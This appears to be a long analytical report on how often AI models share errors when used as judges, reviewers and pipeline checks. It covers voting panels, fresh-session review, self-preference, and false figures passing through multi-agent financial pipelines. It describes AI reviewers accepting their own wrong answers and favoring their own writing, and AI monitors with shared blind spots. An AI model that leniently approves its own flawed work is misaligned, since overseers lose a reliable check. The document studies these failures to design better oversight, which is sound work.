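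Their alternative measures how often two models give the same wrong answer, counting only cases in which at least one of them is wrong. Because some wrong options tempt many models, they estimate the chance baseline from how often wrong answers to the same question coincide among the other 36 of the study's 38 models. Each model answered every question five times, across ten sets of questions. Pairs still made the same mistake more often than this stricter baseline predicts, with an average excess of about 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. But the baseline uses each model's overall error rate, so questions that are hard for every model still add to the excess.

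### What the votes are worth

Kohli measured how much shared errors weaken a panel of nine AI judges. The judges came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of 1,000 pairs of short texts, each judge decided whether the first text implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labeled each pair, and their most common label served as the correct answer.

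The panel's nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and its majority was right 72.0% of the time, barely more than its best single member at 71.8%. Kohli then simulated judges with the same individual error patterns but no tendency to fail together. Their majority was right about 94% of the time, 22 percentage points more than the real panel. On two other datasets, the gap between the simulated and real panels was 14 and 7.6 points, and the best single judge beat the real panel on both. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 cases, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Even when the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, so an office that treats a unanimous vote as enough reason to proceed would be taking a much larger risk than it thinks.

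More complex ways of combining the votes barely helped. A standard statistical method that infers each judge's reliability from the pattern of agreement scored 70.7%, below a plain majority vote. Weighting judges by their known accuracy scored 72.2%. Across four datasets, neither method closed more than 11% of the gap. A third method, which gives less weight to judges with similar errors, closed 21% of the gap on one dataset but did worse than a plain majority vote on another. No weighting can recover the right answer when all nine judges give the same wrong one.

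Kohli also estimated that ten human annotators amount to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the nine models. This is weak evidence that human panels are more independent, because two features of the design favor the humans. The answer key is the human majority, so most people can't be wrong about a case. Kohli also drew ten labels at random for each case instead of following the same ten people, which removes any habits that particular annotators share from one case to the next.

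On the Colombian questions, a majority vote of the 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro alone. If the models' errors had been independent, a majority vote with the same individual accuracies would have been right about 98% of the time, so the weak models on the panel don't explain the result.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested three newer judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, on 400 pairs of responses from RewardBench, a standard test for AI judges. For each pair, the judges chose the better response to a prompt. Their accuracies ranged from 91% to 93%. Their errors correlated at 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Together, the three judges provided as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

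Hossain and colleagues also assembled ten judges by giving two different prompts to each of five smaller open-weight models, which anyone can download. On the same pairs, these ten were worth 3.75 independent judges, but their majority vote was right only 60% of the time, compared with 93% for the three leading models. The effective number measures how much a group adds to one of its own members, not how good that member is.

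### Does a different developer help?

Kim and colleagues used a regression to estimate how the features of a pair of models relate to their rate of agreement. On the ten-option dataset, two models of average accuracy with different developers and different base architectures (the designs they build on) chose the same wrong answer about 40% of the time. A shared developer added 6.6 percentage points and a shared architecture added 7.6. On the four-option dataset, a shared developer added only 2.2 points, whereas agreement rose from 60% to 74% if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the résumés, the effect of a shared developer was not statistically significant.

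Goel and colleagues also found that similarity between models rose with accuracy. They sorted 130 models into five groups by score and compared each model with models from other developers in its own group. The trend appeared on both sets of questions they used.

Kohli's same-family pairs had a φ of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different families. However, the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different families, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each family gave a panel worth 1.9 effective votes, slightly fewer than a typical panel of seven of the nine judges, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard cases. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different developers and 0.40 among three Gemini models. *Shared Item-Level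 Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had 15 small models make rough numerical estimates and found that models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than models from different families.

Manrique and colleagues also found that Claude Opus 4.5 answered more like Gemini 3.1 Pro than like Claude Sonnet 4.5. But this is poor evidence about errors, because their comparison includes questions that both models got right, which makes any two strong models look alike.

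These comparisons are all between different models. Two sessions of the same model may share far more errors, as the φ of 0.916 between two instances of a single model suggests. If each check misses 10% of errors, as in the earlier example, a second check at that φ catches about 8 of every 100 errors the first missed. At the leading judges' φ of 0.56, it would catch about 40. The two φ values come from different tasks, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that a second model can catch additional errors even when it shares many with the first.

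A large difference in ability seems to reduce the overlap between two models' errors more than a difference in brand does. Hossain and colleagues measured a correlation of only 0.07 between a leading model and an open-weight one, but the open-weight judges were right only about two-thirds of the time. Tieman and Markou found that dissimilar prose is another sign of independent errors. They compressed pairs of models' answers to open-ended prompts, as one would compress a computer file, to measure how much structure the texts shared. The excess of shared mistakes was 0.167 among the pairs with the most similar texts and 0.086 among the least similar.

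### Other reasons for failing together

In all these studies a model is wrong when its answer differs from the answer key. Two models can differ from the key together because the key itself is wrong, because the question is ambiguous, because one wrong option is tempting, or because the question is hard. The main analyses control for these to different degrees, and a dash in the table marks no specific control:

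| Study | Wrong keys | Ambiguity | Tempting options | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | – | – | – | – |
| Goel and colleagues | – | – | Assumes all wrong options are equally tempting | Found similarity only slightly higher on hard questions |
| Kohli | Swapped the labels of tied cases | Repeated the count on clear cases | Simulated each judge's usual confusions | Grouped cases by human disagreement |
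| Manrique and colleagues | Inspected the hardest questions | Inspected the hardest questions | – | – |
| Hossain and colleagues | Changed labels at random, for open-weight judges | – | Only one wrong option per case | Adjusted for what open-weight judges found hard |
| Tieman and Markou | – | – | Estimated from other models | – |

Errors in the answer key are the most serious problem for the claim that better models share more errors. Suppose two judges choose between two responses, each is actually wrong on 4% of pairs, and their errors are independent. If the key is also wrong on 4% of pairs, both judges usually answer those pairs correctly but are marked wrong. Each judge then appears to be wrong about 8% of the time, and their errors appear to correlate at 0.46. If each judge were instead actually wrong on 34% of pairs, the same flawed key would produce an apparent correlation of only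 0.02.

RewardBench may have far fewer bad labels than the example, but the example shows that a modest number can produce at least part of the pattern that Kim, Goel, Hossain and their colleagues found. When Hossain and colleagues changed up to 10% of the labels at random, the correlation hardly changed. But they report this test for the open-weight judges, for which the arithmetic predicts almost no effect. On 300 further pairs, from a dataset about safety, the three leading judges disagreed with the dataset's labels 29% of the time, and their errors correlated at 0.60. Some of these errors may reflect a shared opinion about which response is better.

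Wrong answer keys seem to be less of a problem in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*. An audit flagged 5.5% of the questions as possibly having a wrong key, but removing them changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%. Estimates by different models correlated at 0.59, which makes 30 estimates equivalent to 1.65 independent ones. These models do seem to err together, but they are small, and bad keys matter less for small models.

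Ambiguity explains some of the cases where every model was wrong. In 22 of the 51 cases that all of Kohli's judges got wrong, no label had the support of half the annotators. Of the five Colombian questions that all 15 models missed, one depended on a document the models didn't have, one was ambiguous, and one concerned a contested doctrine. In the other two, the correct answer was an option like "both" or "none of the above". Another of the ten hardest questions had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)". But ambiguity can't explain most of the overlap. On the 179 cases where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, Kohli's nine judges still had only 2.7 effective votes.

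The format of an exam can also make models agree. In Ali (2026), *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, the largest pattern in 24 models' errors, apart from overall skill, came from a preference for certain answer letters. The pattern followed the letters when Ali rotated the options, and it depended largely on one small model. A briefing has no answer letters, so this preference could not cause agreement there. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) controlled for such habits by shuffling each model's wrong answers among the questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude models still tended to share confident wrong answers, but the test had only 46 questions, and one of the comparisons was not statistically significant.

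Tempting options and hard questions cause real errors, so a ministry estimating how many errors will get through should include them. If every model chooses "31 in every 100", the ministry has a wrong briefing and a reviewer that accepts it, whether or not people would have made the same mistake. The ministry should adjust for difficulty only when it wants to know whether models' errors overlap more than those of other checkers would. Most of the overlap remains after such adjustments. On RewardBench, Hossain and colleagues found a correlation among leading models of 0.465 before adjusting for difficulty and 0.467 after. Kohli found that human disagreement explained about 7% of the panel's accuracy gap on the main dataset, or 13.5% with finer groups. However, both studies measured difficulty by the errors or disagreements of other judges, so they may miss cases that are hard only for strong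 models.

### Grading answers that share the judge's errors

A model that grades other models' answers tends to accept mistakes it would have made itself. Kim and colleagues showed this by counting an answer as correct whenever it matched the judge model's own answer. The judges overrated less accurate models, especially those from the same developer, because shared wrong answers counted as correct. They underrated more accurate models because a correct answer was marked wrong whenever the judge had that question wrong.

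Goel and colleagues had 39 models answer 8,707 questions in their own words, and nine judges marked each answer right or wrong without seeing the key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Qwen2.5-7B had scored lower than Llama-3.1-70B on the multiple-choice version of the questions, with 41% against 51%.

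All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. Much of this correlation reflects accuracy, since models that resemble an accurate judge tend to be accurate themselves. With accuracy held constant, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained significant for every judge. Goel and colleagues point out that this doesn't prove similarity causes the higher marks. Showing that would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it worse.

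Kim and colleagues simulated candidate screening at 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would get no interview anywhere. If all the firms used one model, 75% would get none. When each firm picked one of the 20 models at random, about 20% still got none, though some of them were presumably poor candidates. A shared model also had a benefit when each firm had one place to fill. The people who were hired got jobs they liked better, because the top applicants had several offers to choose from. An organization that screens candidates in several stages can expect a similar overlap between models, so if one model undervalues a good applicant, the next is unlikely to correct the mistake.

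### From exam answers to a missed error

AI models share errors on numerical forecasts as well as on multiple-choice questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.77 on average, whereas 0.1 to 0.3 is typical among human forecasters. The human figures come from other work. Forecasting also exaggerates the overlap somewhat, because two forecasters who independently put an event at 60% are both 40 points too low if it happens.

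But estimating or choosing an answer is a different task from finding a mistake in someone else's text. A multiple-choice question shows the model the correct answer. An exam question about the bus pass that included "2 in 100" as an option would give the model the idea that the reviewer of the briefing lacked. Two models might therefore both answer the exam question correctly and both accept the briefing.

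The exam figures could also be too pessimistic. The models took the Colombian test without documents or internet access, so many of the shared errors were gaps in knowledge, such as a ruling more recent than the training data. A ministry can fill many such gaps by giving its reviewer the full evaluation. But unlike models taking an exam, which don't see each other's answers, a reviewer reads the draft and may repeat its errors.

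In the Colombian study, the best model chose the right option 90.5% of the time on multiple-choice questions, but no model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for correctness when it had to write its own answer. The models ranked nearly the same in both formats, so multiple-choice scores were a good guide to which model was better, but they didn't reliably predict how often a model would be right when writing its own answers. The 87% figure covers only the multiple-choice questions, so it doesn't show how often two models would make the same mistake in written answers.

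## Experiments in which one AI model reviews another's work

Bhardwaj and colleagues ran 18,000 tests in which one AI agent passed its output to a second. The agents worked on small retail and financial tasks, called *missions*, such as totaling an order, applying a refund policy, keeping a discount under its cap, comparing a payment with a limit, screening a name against a watchlist or including a required disclaimer. Ordinary code, not an AI model, checked whether each agent had met every hard requirement.

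The first agent was always Mistral Small, a modest open-weight model from Mistral. The second was another copy in 6,000 missions, a smaller Mistral model in another 6,000, and Google's Gemma 3 in the rest. When both agents were Mistral Small, the first failed on 39% of missions and the second on 37%. If these failures had been independent, both agents would have failed on 14.6% of missions, but both failed on 36.3%. Both failed on 2,177 of the 2,418 missions (90%) in which at least one did.

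A same-model reviewer wouldn't necessarily miss 90% of errors. The second agent had its own requirements to meet and wasn't assigned to look for the first agent's mistakes, and bad input could make it fail without any shared weakness. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore also ran copies side by side, with neither seeing the other's work. Both copies still failed on about 83% of the missions where either did, so errors passed from one agent to the next can't be the whole explanation, and probably aren't most of it.

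Using a different model for the second agent weakened the association between the two agents' failures. In addition to the 90% figure, the table gives the share of the first agent's failures on which the second also failed, and the *odds ratio*. The odds ratio divides the second agent's odds of failing after the first has failed by its odds of failing after the first has succeeded, so a ratio of 1 means no association.

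| Second agent | Its failure rate | Both failed, where either did | Both failed, where the first did | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the first | 37% | 90% | 92% | 784 |
| Smaller Mistral model | 51% | 74% | 97% | 131 |
| Gemma 3 | 37% | 79% | 87% | 107 |

Both substitutes greatly reduced the odds ratio, and two other arrangements of agents gave the same result. Whether the substitute came from the same developer or a different one made no consistent difference, although Bhardwaj and colleagues had predicted that it would. They tested only one substitute of each kind and say that this can't support a general policy on buying from several developers.

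The fourth column is less encouraging than the odds ratios. Replacing the copy with Gemma would have reduced the share of the first agent's failures on which the second agent also failed only from 92% to 87%. With the smaller Mistral model, the share rose because that model failed on half of all missions. It was both different from the first agent and worse, so the experiment can't separate the effects of those two differences. Unequal failure rates also explain why φ was lower for the smaller Mistral model (0.75) than for Gemma (0.82). The odds ratio avoids this problem, but Bhardwaj and colleagues disclose that they chose it as their main measure only after seeing the data.

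A better first agent made a larger difference than any change to the second. In a smaller run, Grok 4.5 went first and failed on under 2% of missions, and the failure rate of the Mistral model that went second fell from 37% to 6%. But the second agent also failed on all 33 of the missions that Grok failed.

### Looking for planted errors

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) studied reviewers whose only job was to find mistakes. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean, and planted five errors in each. Claude itself, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash then reviewed the work in a total of 900 sessions. A program matched their reports to the 150 planted errors.

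A Claude review in a fresh session found 56 of 150 errors. Of the 94 it missed, a second fresh Claude session found 8 and GPT-5.4 found 29. As a second check, Claude therefore missed 91% of the remaining errors and GPT-5.4 missed 69%. In total, the two Claude reviews found 64 errors (42.7%), while the first Claude review and the GPT-5.4 review found 85 (56.7%).

Song had three runs of each review to combine, and each headline figure comes from the pair that found the most errors. Mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors and Claude pairs between 30.0% and 42.7%, so the worst mixed pair did slightly better than the best Claude pair. However, the matching program may have helped the mixed pairs, because it compared reviews with Korean descriptions of the errors, and 20 of Claude's 30 fresh reviews in the first run were in English.

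GPT-5.4 may also simply have been the better reviewer. On the 29 documents and programs with complete data, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors, almost as many as the 82 found by the mixed pair, and the difference could easily be chance. Flash, the weakest reviewer, also came from a different developer than Claude, but it scored no higher than Claude reviewing its own work. Song concludes that the experiment doesn't separate the effect of a reviewer's independence from that of its ability.

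The best reviewer also depended on the type of text. Song scored reviews by F1, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of reported errors that matched a planted one. On code, a fresh Claude session scored highest. On the tutorials, the texts most like a briefing, all six ways of using another developer's model beat all four ways of using Claude. Even good reviewers missed most of the important omissions. A fresh Claude session found 19% of those planted, and GPT-5.4 found 21%. The missing comparison group in the bus-pass briefing is an omission of this kind, so at those rates, changing the reviewer would have made little difference to whether it was caught.

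A reviewer from another developer also makes mistakes of its own. The outside models made 1,995 reports that matched no planted error. Using a keyword search, Song attributed 187 of these to gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. Most of the 187 were claims that some feature or tool didn't exist, apparently because the reviewer had no information about it.

### Reviewers that reject correct work

In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, Tanveer (2026) tracked each rejected solution through to its final answer. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted 100 olympiad mathematics problems and got 52 right. Each reviewer then accepted or rejected the same solutions without seeing the answer key. When a reviewer rejected a solution, Flash-Lite received the critique and could revise once.

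| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 52% |
| Flash-Lite itself | 41 of 48 | 18 of 52 | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b (another family) | 27 of 48 | 1 of 52 | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (weak) | 2 of 48 | 0 of 52 | 52% |

When Flash-Lite reviewed its own answers, it had the lowest miss rate, 15% compared with 44% for gpt-oss-20b. The usual account of shared blind spots predicts the opposite, that a model will accept its own mistakes. But Flash-Lite rejected answers readily, including more than a third of its own correct ones. In one case it rejected the correct answer, 17, citing an irrelevant theorem about circles, and the solver changed the answer to 7.

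Most of these false alarms did no harm because the solver ignored them. Flash-Lite kept its answer in 15 of the 18 cases and changed a correct answer to a wrong one in the other three. If it had changed its answer every time, its final accuracy would have been about 43%, worse than with no review. The low rate of damage is therefore not evidence that the reviewer was good.

Only the improvement from 52% to 64% was statistically significant. The two reviewers' final accuracies did not differ significantly (p = 0.238), so the experiment doesn't establish that cross-model review produced better answers than same-model review. gpt-oss-20b did raise far fewer false alarms, but its miss rate may be overstated because a usage limit cut off 16% of its reviews and Tanveer counted those as acceptances.

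The better reviewer for an organization depends on how much harm false alarms do there. Suppose a ministry produces 200 briefings a year, 20 of them wrong, and its reviewers have the rates in the table. The same-model reviewer misses 3 wrong briefings and flags 79 briefings in total, of which 62 are sound. The cross-model reviewer misses 9 and flags 15, of which 3 or 4 are sound. An official could read 15 flagged briefings carefully. If 79 are flagged and most are sound, the official may well start to dismiss the flags, which would make the low miss rate of little use.

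### A different family with the same errors

Pairing models from different families, which would be a simple rule for any organization to follow, failed in a fact-checking experiment in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026). Four open-weight models each read the same passages on 300 claims and judged whether the passages supported each claim, refuted it, conflicted or didn't settle it. Two were a small and a large version of Alibaba's Qwen, and a third was Google's Gemma.

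The large Qwen and Gemma scored 0.78 when compared with each other on a simpler form of Goel and colleagues' similarity measure, where 0 again means chance-level similarity. The two sizes of Qwen scored 0.52. The large Qwen and Gemma were both wrong on 124 claims and gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them.

The large Qwen and Gemma were alike mostly in how strictly they judged the evidence. For example, one claim named two men who went to prison for throwing bacon at a mosque, but the passage described the crime and the eight-month sentences without giving names. Both models followed the letter of their instructions and answered that the evidence was insufficient. The small Qwen accepted the claim, as the human fact-checkers had. Overall, it got 186 claims right, while the two larger models got 156 and 157 and declined to decide much more often.

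The same researchers then built a small pipeline. Two proposing roles picked quotations for and against a claim, and an auditor judged each quotation without being told which side it was meant to help. Code then used the auditor's judgments to reach a verdict or return none. One test paired the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals with unrelated passages. With the small Qwen in every role, both proposers offered a passage about "a prank website called React 365" as evidence against the claim, the auditor accepted it, and the pipeline declared the claim refuted. When the large Qwen was the auditor, it recognized that the passage proved nothing, so in this case a different size of model from the same family was enough to stop a shared misreading.

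Changing the auditor's family was less useful. Pavlíček and colleagues looked at claims that the large Qwen had got wrong on its own and for which the pipeline reached a verdict. With the large Qwen as auditor, 24 of 52 verdicts were wrong, compared with 32 of 59 with Gemma. The result depended on the auditor and hardly at all on the proposers, since pipelines with the same auditor but different proposers ended the same way on 85% to 95% of claims.

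Measured differences in errors seemed a better guide than model family. Where the pipeline had a verdict, the researchers used it in place of a single model's. The gain was 10 percentage points for the combination whose errors least resembled that model's (a similarity of 0.34) and 3 points for the one whose errors resembled them most (0.65).

However, the experiment covered only six combinations, which started from two different models, and the large Qwen had more room to improve than the small one. Three of the four combinations that started from the large Qwen gained about 7 points each, although their similarity ranged from 0.43 to 0.54, so the pattern depends largely on the fourth, which gained 10 points. That gain only brought the large Qwen up to 186 correct verdicts, the same number the small Qwen reached alone.

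### Does a fresh session make a review independent?

The easiest way to get another reviewer is to open a new session, and Song (2026) makes a reasonable case for this in *Cross-Context Review*. The session in which a model wrote a document also contains its instructions, reasoning and false starts, so a model that reviews the document there may favor its earlier decisions. In a new session, the model sees only the text. Song also cites Ken Tsui's finding that models often fail to correct an error in their own output but correct the identical error when someone else presents it.

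The argument is about the conversation, though, and a new session removes only the conversation. The weights are the same.

Song tested the idea on the 30 texts described above and at first reported that fresh-session review beat every alternative. A later audit found that in one run of ordinary same-session reviews, 92% of the reported findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. Song could not confirm that those findings came from the model and dropped the run. Without it, fresh-session review had an F1 of 28.6%, compared with 27.1% for a single review in the original session, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.26). A second review in the original session was clearly worse, at 21.7%. The remaining results support only the advice that anyone who wants a second review should do it in a new session.

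The overlap in findings also suggests that starting a new session does little to change which errors the model finds. Of the errors that at least one of two reviews found, both reviews found 52% when each was a fresh Claude session, and 60% when one was a fresh session and the other took place in the original session. The overlap fell to 46% between fresh Claude sessions and GPT-5.4 reviews.

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested the claim more directly. Six small open-weight models answered questions about medical images. Each model then judged wrong answers by all six, in a fresh session and without knowing which model had written them. All six were more lenient towards their own errors, which would not be expected if the leniency came from the old conversation or the author's name. After adjusting for each model's general leniency and how convincing its errors were,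 the odds of accepting a wrong answer were between 2.3 and 8.5 times as high when it was the reviewer's own. A reviewer that accepts 60% of other models' wrong answers would therefore accept between 78% and 93% of its own.

Jin and colleagues also asked the model to solve the problem again from the image, without showing it the answer under review. When the first answer was wrong, the new one repeated the error or was compatible with it in 79% of cases. Rereading the bus-pass evaluation could fail in the same way. These were small models doing a difficult visual task, and a strong model reading text would presumably repeat its errors less often. But the experiment shows that a fresh session does not always prevent repeated errors.

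A new session can still be useful if it differs from the first in more than lacking the earlier context. *VeriHarness* (2026) attributes the benefits of same-model review to things such as a narrower task, a targeted search for evidence, and several competing drafts whose disagreements show where to look. In a small example, one fresh session found 15 errors in Song's own manuscript, including numbers that didn't match between the abstract and the tables. Another session, which concentrated on the references, found that 7 of 15 entries had invented or incorrect author names, which the earlier reviewer had missed. Jin and colleagues also had some success with narrower questions. They had the model examine one visual detail that would determine the correct answer, without telling it which answer the detail favored. This caught 24% of the wrong answers that the model had accepted, but it also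 overturned 12% of the correct ones.

### Do models favor their own writing?

A reviewing model might also pass bad work because it favors the writing style. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) reported that models judging summaries tended to prefer their own, which is usually called *self-preference*. This differs from a shared blind spot because a self-preferring judge might be able to see the error if the same text came from someone else.

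A model that prefers its own summary may be right if it wrote the better one. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) therefore uses other models as referees and counts self-preference as bias only when the referees prefer the other summary. On news summaries, some self-preference remained after this correction, including when the judge knew which summary it had written. According to *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), models also judge output more leniently when the conversation marks it as their own, though the effect is weaker and less consistent for plain question answering.

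The size of the bias is now in serious doubt. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) reproduces four prominent self-preference studies and adds a control for how unsure the judge was. A judge that can't tell which of two answers is better will often pick the worse one, and when that answer happens to be its own, a simple count includes the error as favoritism. On average, uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. Half of the experiments that had reported self-preference lost statistical significance, and 44% should have shown no bias or a bias in the other direction. A smaller effect remains in some models and tasks.

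That correction doesn't make same-model review any safer. If a model approves bad work because it can't tell good from bad on the questions another copy of the same model got wrong, it is still an unreliable check. The leniency that Jin and colleagues measured may be mostly due to this inability, since short answers to medical questions offer little style to recognize. The cause does affect the remedy, because hiding the author's name could reduce favoritism but wouldn't give the reviewer knowledge it lacks.

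In hiring, favoritism by a screening model would matter even if nobody made a factual error. Applicants now use language models to write their résumés, and employers use them to screen applicants. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) starts from 2,245 résumés that people wrote before such tools were common. The researchers had models write equivalent versions and then act as screeners, controlling for the quality of the content. They report that models favor résumés they wrote themselves, enough to distort the evaluation. An applicant could then gain an advantage by happening to use the same model as the employer. Similarly, a model reviewing a ministry's briefings might judge those in its own style more leniently than one a specialist wrote by hand.

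### Why the experiments disagree

Pavlíček and colleagues found no benefit from using a reviewer from a different model family, and neither did Bhardwaj and colleagues when the reviewer was already a different model. In the broadest comparison, *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) did find a benefit. They had open-weight models check each other's answers to nine sets of problems and measured how much accuracy rose when only the accepted answers were counted. If a model is right 60% of the time and the answers its reviewer accepts are right 75% of the time, the gain is 15 percentage points. Gains were smallest when models checked their own answers, slightly larger within a family and largest across families. Reviewers also accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own.

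Both findings can be true. Changing families can help on average across many pairs even if particular pairs, such as the large Qwen and Gemma, make almost the same errors. Bhardwaj and colleagues had only one pair of each kind, so they could easily have missed a modest average effect. However, an organization buys a particular pair and can infer little about that pair from the average.

Differences in ability complicate all these comparisons. A model that checks itself always reviews a writer of its own strength, while a cross-family average includes many weaker writers. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of reviewers on difficult mathematics, the easiest errors for every reviewer to find were those of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three writers. As a reviewer, Sonnet couldn't find errors in the stronger models' work. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 both did worst on Gemini's errors, so those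 errors may just have been subtle, rather than a sign that Gemini has a blind spot for its own mistakes. Separating ability from independence would require comparing two different models that fail equally often, which Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge they didn't do.

Lu and colleagues found the largest gains in mathematics and logic puzzles, where checking an answer, such as a completed Sudoku, is often easier than finding it. Checking a factual answer takes much the same knowledge as writing it, so a second copy of a model lacks whatever knowledge the first copy lacked. Stronger models had little to gain from checking their own answers even on suitable tasks, perhaps because they already check as they work. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the answers from one recent model family and in only 1% to 2% of those from two older ones.

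The experiments also differ in whether a model tends to repeat its errors, though none of them varied this directly. Flash-Lite caught 85% of its own wrong answers in mathematics, whereas the medical-image models usually gave the same wrong answer again. A long calculation can go wrong in a different place each time, and a second session that calculates correctly will notice the mismatch. A model that misreads an image or a table tends to misread it the same way each time. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, the chance of missing an error stays between 0 and 1 when errors vary from one attempt to the next, but moves towards 1 when they repeat.

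Searching a long text probably falls in between, because reviewers don't look equally hard at every line. Calculated from Song's counts, the correlation (φ) between misses was only about 0.3 for Claude and GPT-5.4, and no more than about 0.5 for two Claude sessions. Bhardwaj and colleagues measured far higher values on short tasks with fixed rules: 0.82 for different models and 0.92 for the same model. Some of the gap may be due to noise from Song's matching program, which would make any two reviewers look more independent than they are.

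## Experiments with several AI stages in a row

A reviewer of a first draft can see the sentence that contains a mistake, but by the third or fourth stage of a pipeline, that sentence may be gone, and other figures and arguments may depend on it. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) followed false figures through a pipeline of four AI agents that wrote financial reports. A researcher agent extracted figures from company filings, an analyst calculated growth rates and ratios from them, a writer turned the results into a report of 300 to 500 words, and a reviewer checked the report. Only the researcher saw the filings. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played all four roles.

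The pipeline worked through 140 questions. Each time the researcher agent finished, a program changed two or three of its numbers, 346 in all. It moved dollar amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 percentage points.

### A false figure becomes an approved conclusion

Singh and Pawar illustrate the process with Boeing. The researcher's notes put the company's cost of goods sold at $71.2 billion, but the true figure was $63.1 billion. The analyst calculates that costs rose 8.3% over the year. The writer reports that Boeing "faced significant cost headwinds" and mentions supply chain disruptions. The reviewer sees only the report, finds its reasoning sound and approves it.

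An 8.3% rise to $71.2 billion implies costs of about $65.7 billion the year before. If the $65.7 billion was right, Boeing's costs fell by about 4%, and the writer explained an increase that never happened. To catch the error at the end, the reviewer would have had to trace the headwinds back to the growth rate, then to the cost figure, and then to a filing the reviewer didn't have.

Singh and Pawar used two detectors to see how hard the 346 false figures were to find at each stage. One was GPT-4o, which acted as a forensic auditor without access to the filings and flagged whatever looked suspicious. The other was a simple program that compared the numbers in the text with reference values.

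| Output of | Found by GPT-4o | Found by the program | Found by at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72% | 92% | 98% |
| Analyst | 60% | 73% | 84% |
| Writer | 53% | 65% | 76% |
| Reviewer | 51% | 67% | 76% |

Nearly all of the decline came from the analyst and writer stages, which transformed the text. By the end, 82 false figures escaped both detectors. Singh and Pawar conclude that the pipeline had made them invisible, but some may have dropped out of the text. In a later run with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in every role and no checks, only 61% of the false figures were still in the final report. The largest loss came when the writer condensed the analysis. A missing figure can't be flagged, so some of the missed errors in the first experiment were probably harmless omissions. Omitting a false figure isn't always harmless, though, because a growth rate calculated from it may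 remain.

### Checks at each handoff and a check at the end

Singh and Pawar then compared three versions of the Gemini pipeline. One had no checks, one had a check after the final stage, and one had a check at each of the three handoffs. The checks were ordinary code that compared numbers with reference values and allowed a difference of 2%. When a handoff check found a false number, it attached a correction for the next agent.

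| Version | False figures still in the final report | Reports with no false figure |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 60.7% | 19% |
| Check at the end | 58.4% | 20% |
| Check at each handoff | 16.2% | 69% |

Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than the method. However, the final check could only report false figures, not reduce their number, because no agent came after it to correct them. The 2-point difference from the version without checks is about what two runs of the same pipeline might produce by chance. The experiment therefore compares three checks that could change the report with one that couldn't. An auditor who can send a report back would do better than 58%, but the experiment doesn't show by how much.

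Checking early still makes sense because both detectors found more of the false figures in the researcher's notes than in the final text, although omissions explain some of that difference.

The handoff checks also had the right answers to work from, which few organizations could provide. They raised only one false alarm in 266 interventions. A ministry's check would have to look the number up in the evaluation, and might misread the table as the drafter did. In 87 of the 266 interventions, the false number disappeared but the next agent failed to insert the right one, which left a gap in the report.

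### Three checks with the same weakness

The first handoff check caught 75.4% of the false figures, the second 51.7% and the third 10.7%. Together they caught 76.9%. If their misses had been independent, only 10.6% of the false figures (0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893) would have got past all three, and the checks would have caught about 89%.

The first check caught 261 figures and missed 85. The other two together caught only 5 of those 85, while independent checks with the same catch rates as these two would have caught about 48. This is probably because all three checks were the same program with the same reference values. If the program couldn't match a number because of its format, such as "71200" in a table of millions, all three checks could miss it.

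The catch rates are shares of all 346 figures, including any that had already disappeared, so the multiplication is only approximate. But omissions can't explain most of the shortfall, because without checks, 92% of the false figures were still present after the analyst, where the second check ran. All three checks missed 23.1% of the false figures, more than twice the predicted 10.6%. Singh and Pawar instead compare the prediction with the 16.2% that survived, which makes the formula look nearly right, but that share is lower because some of the figures that no check caught dropped out anyway.

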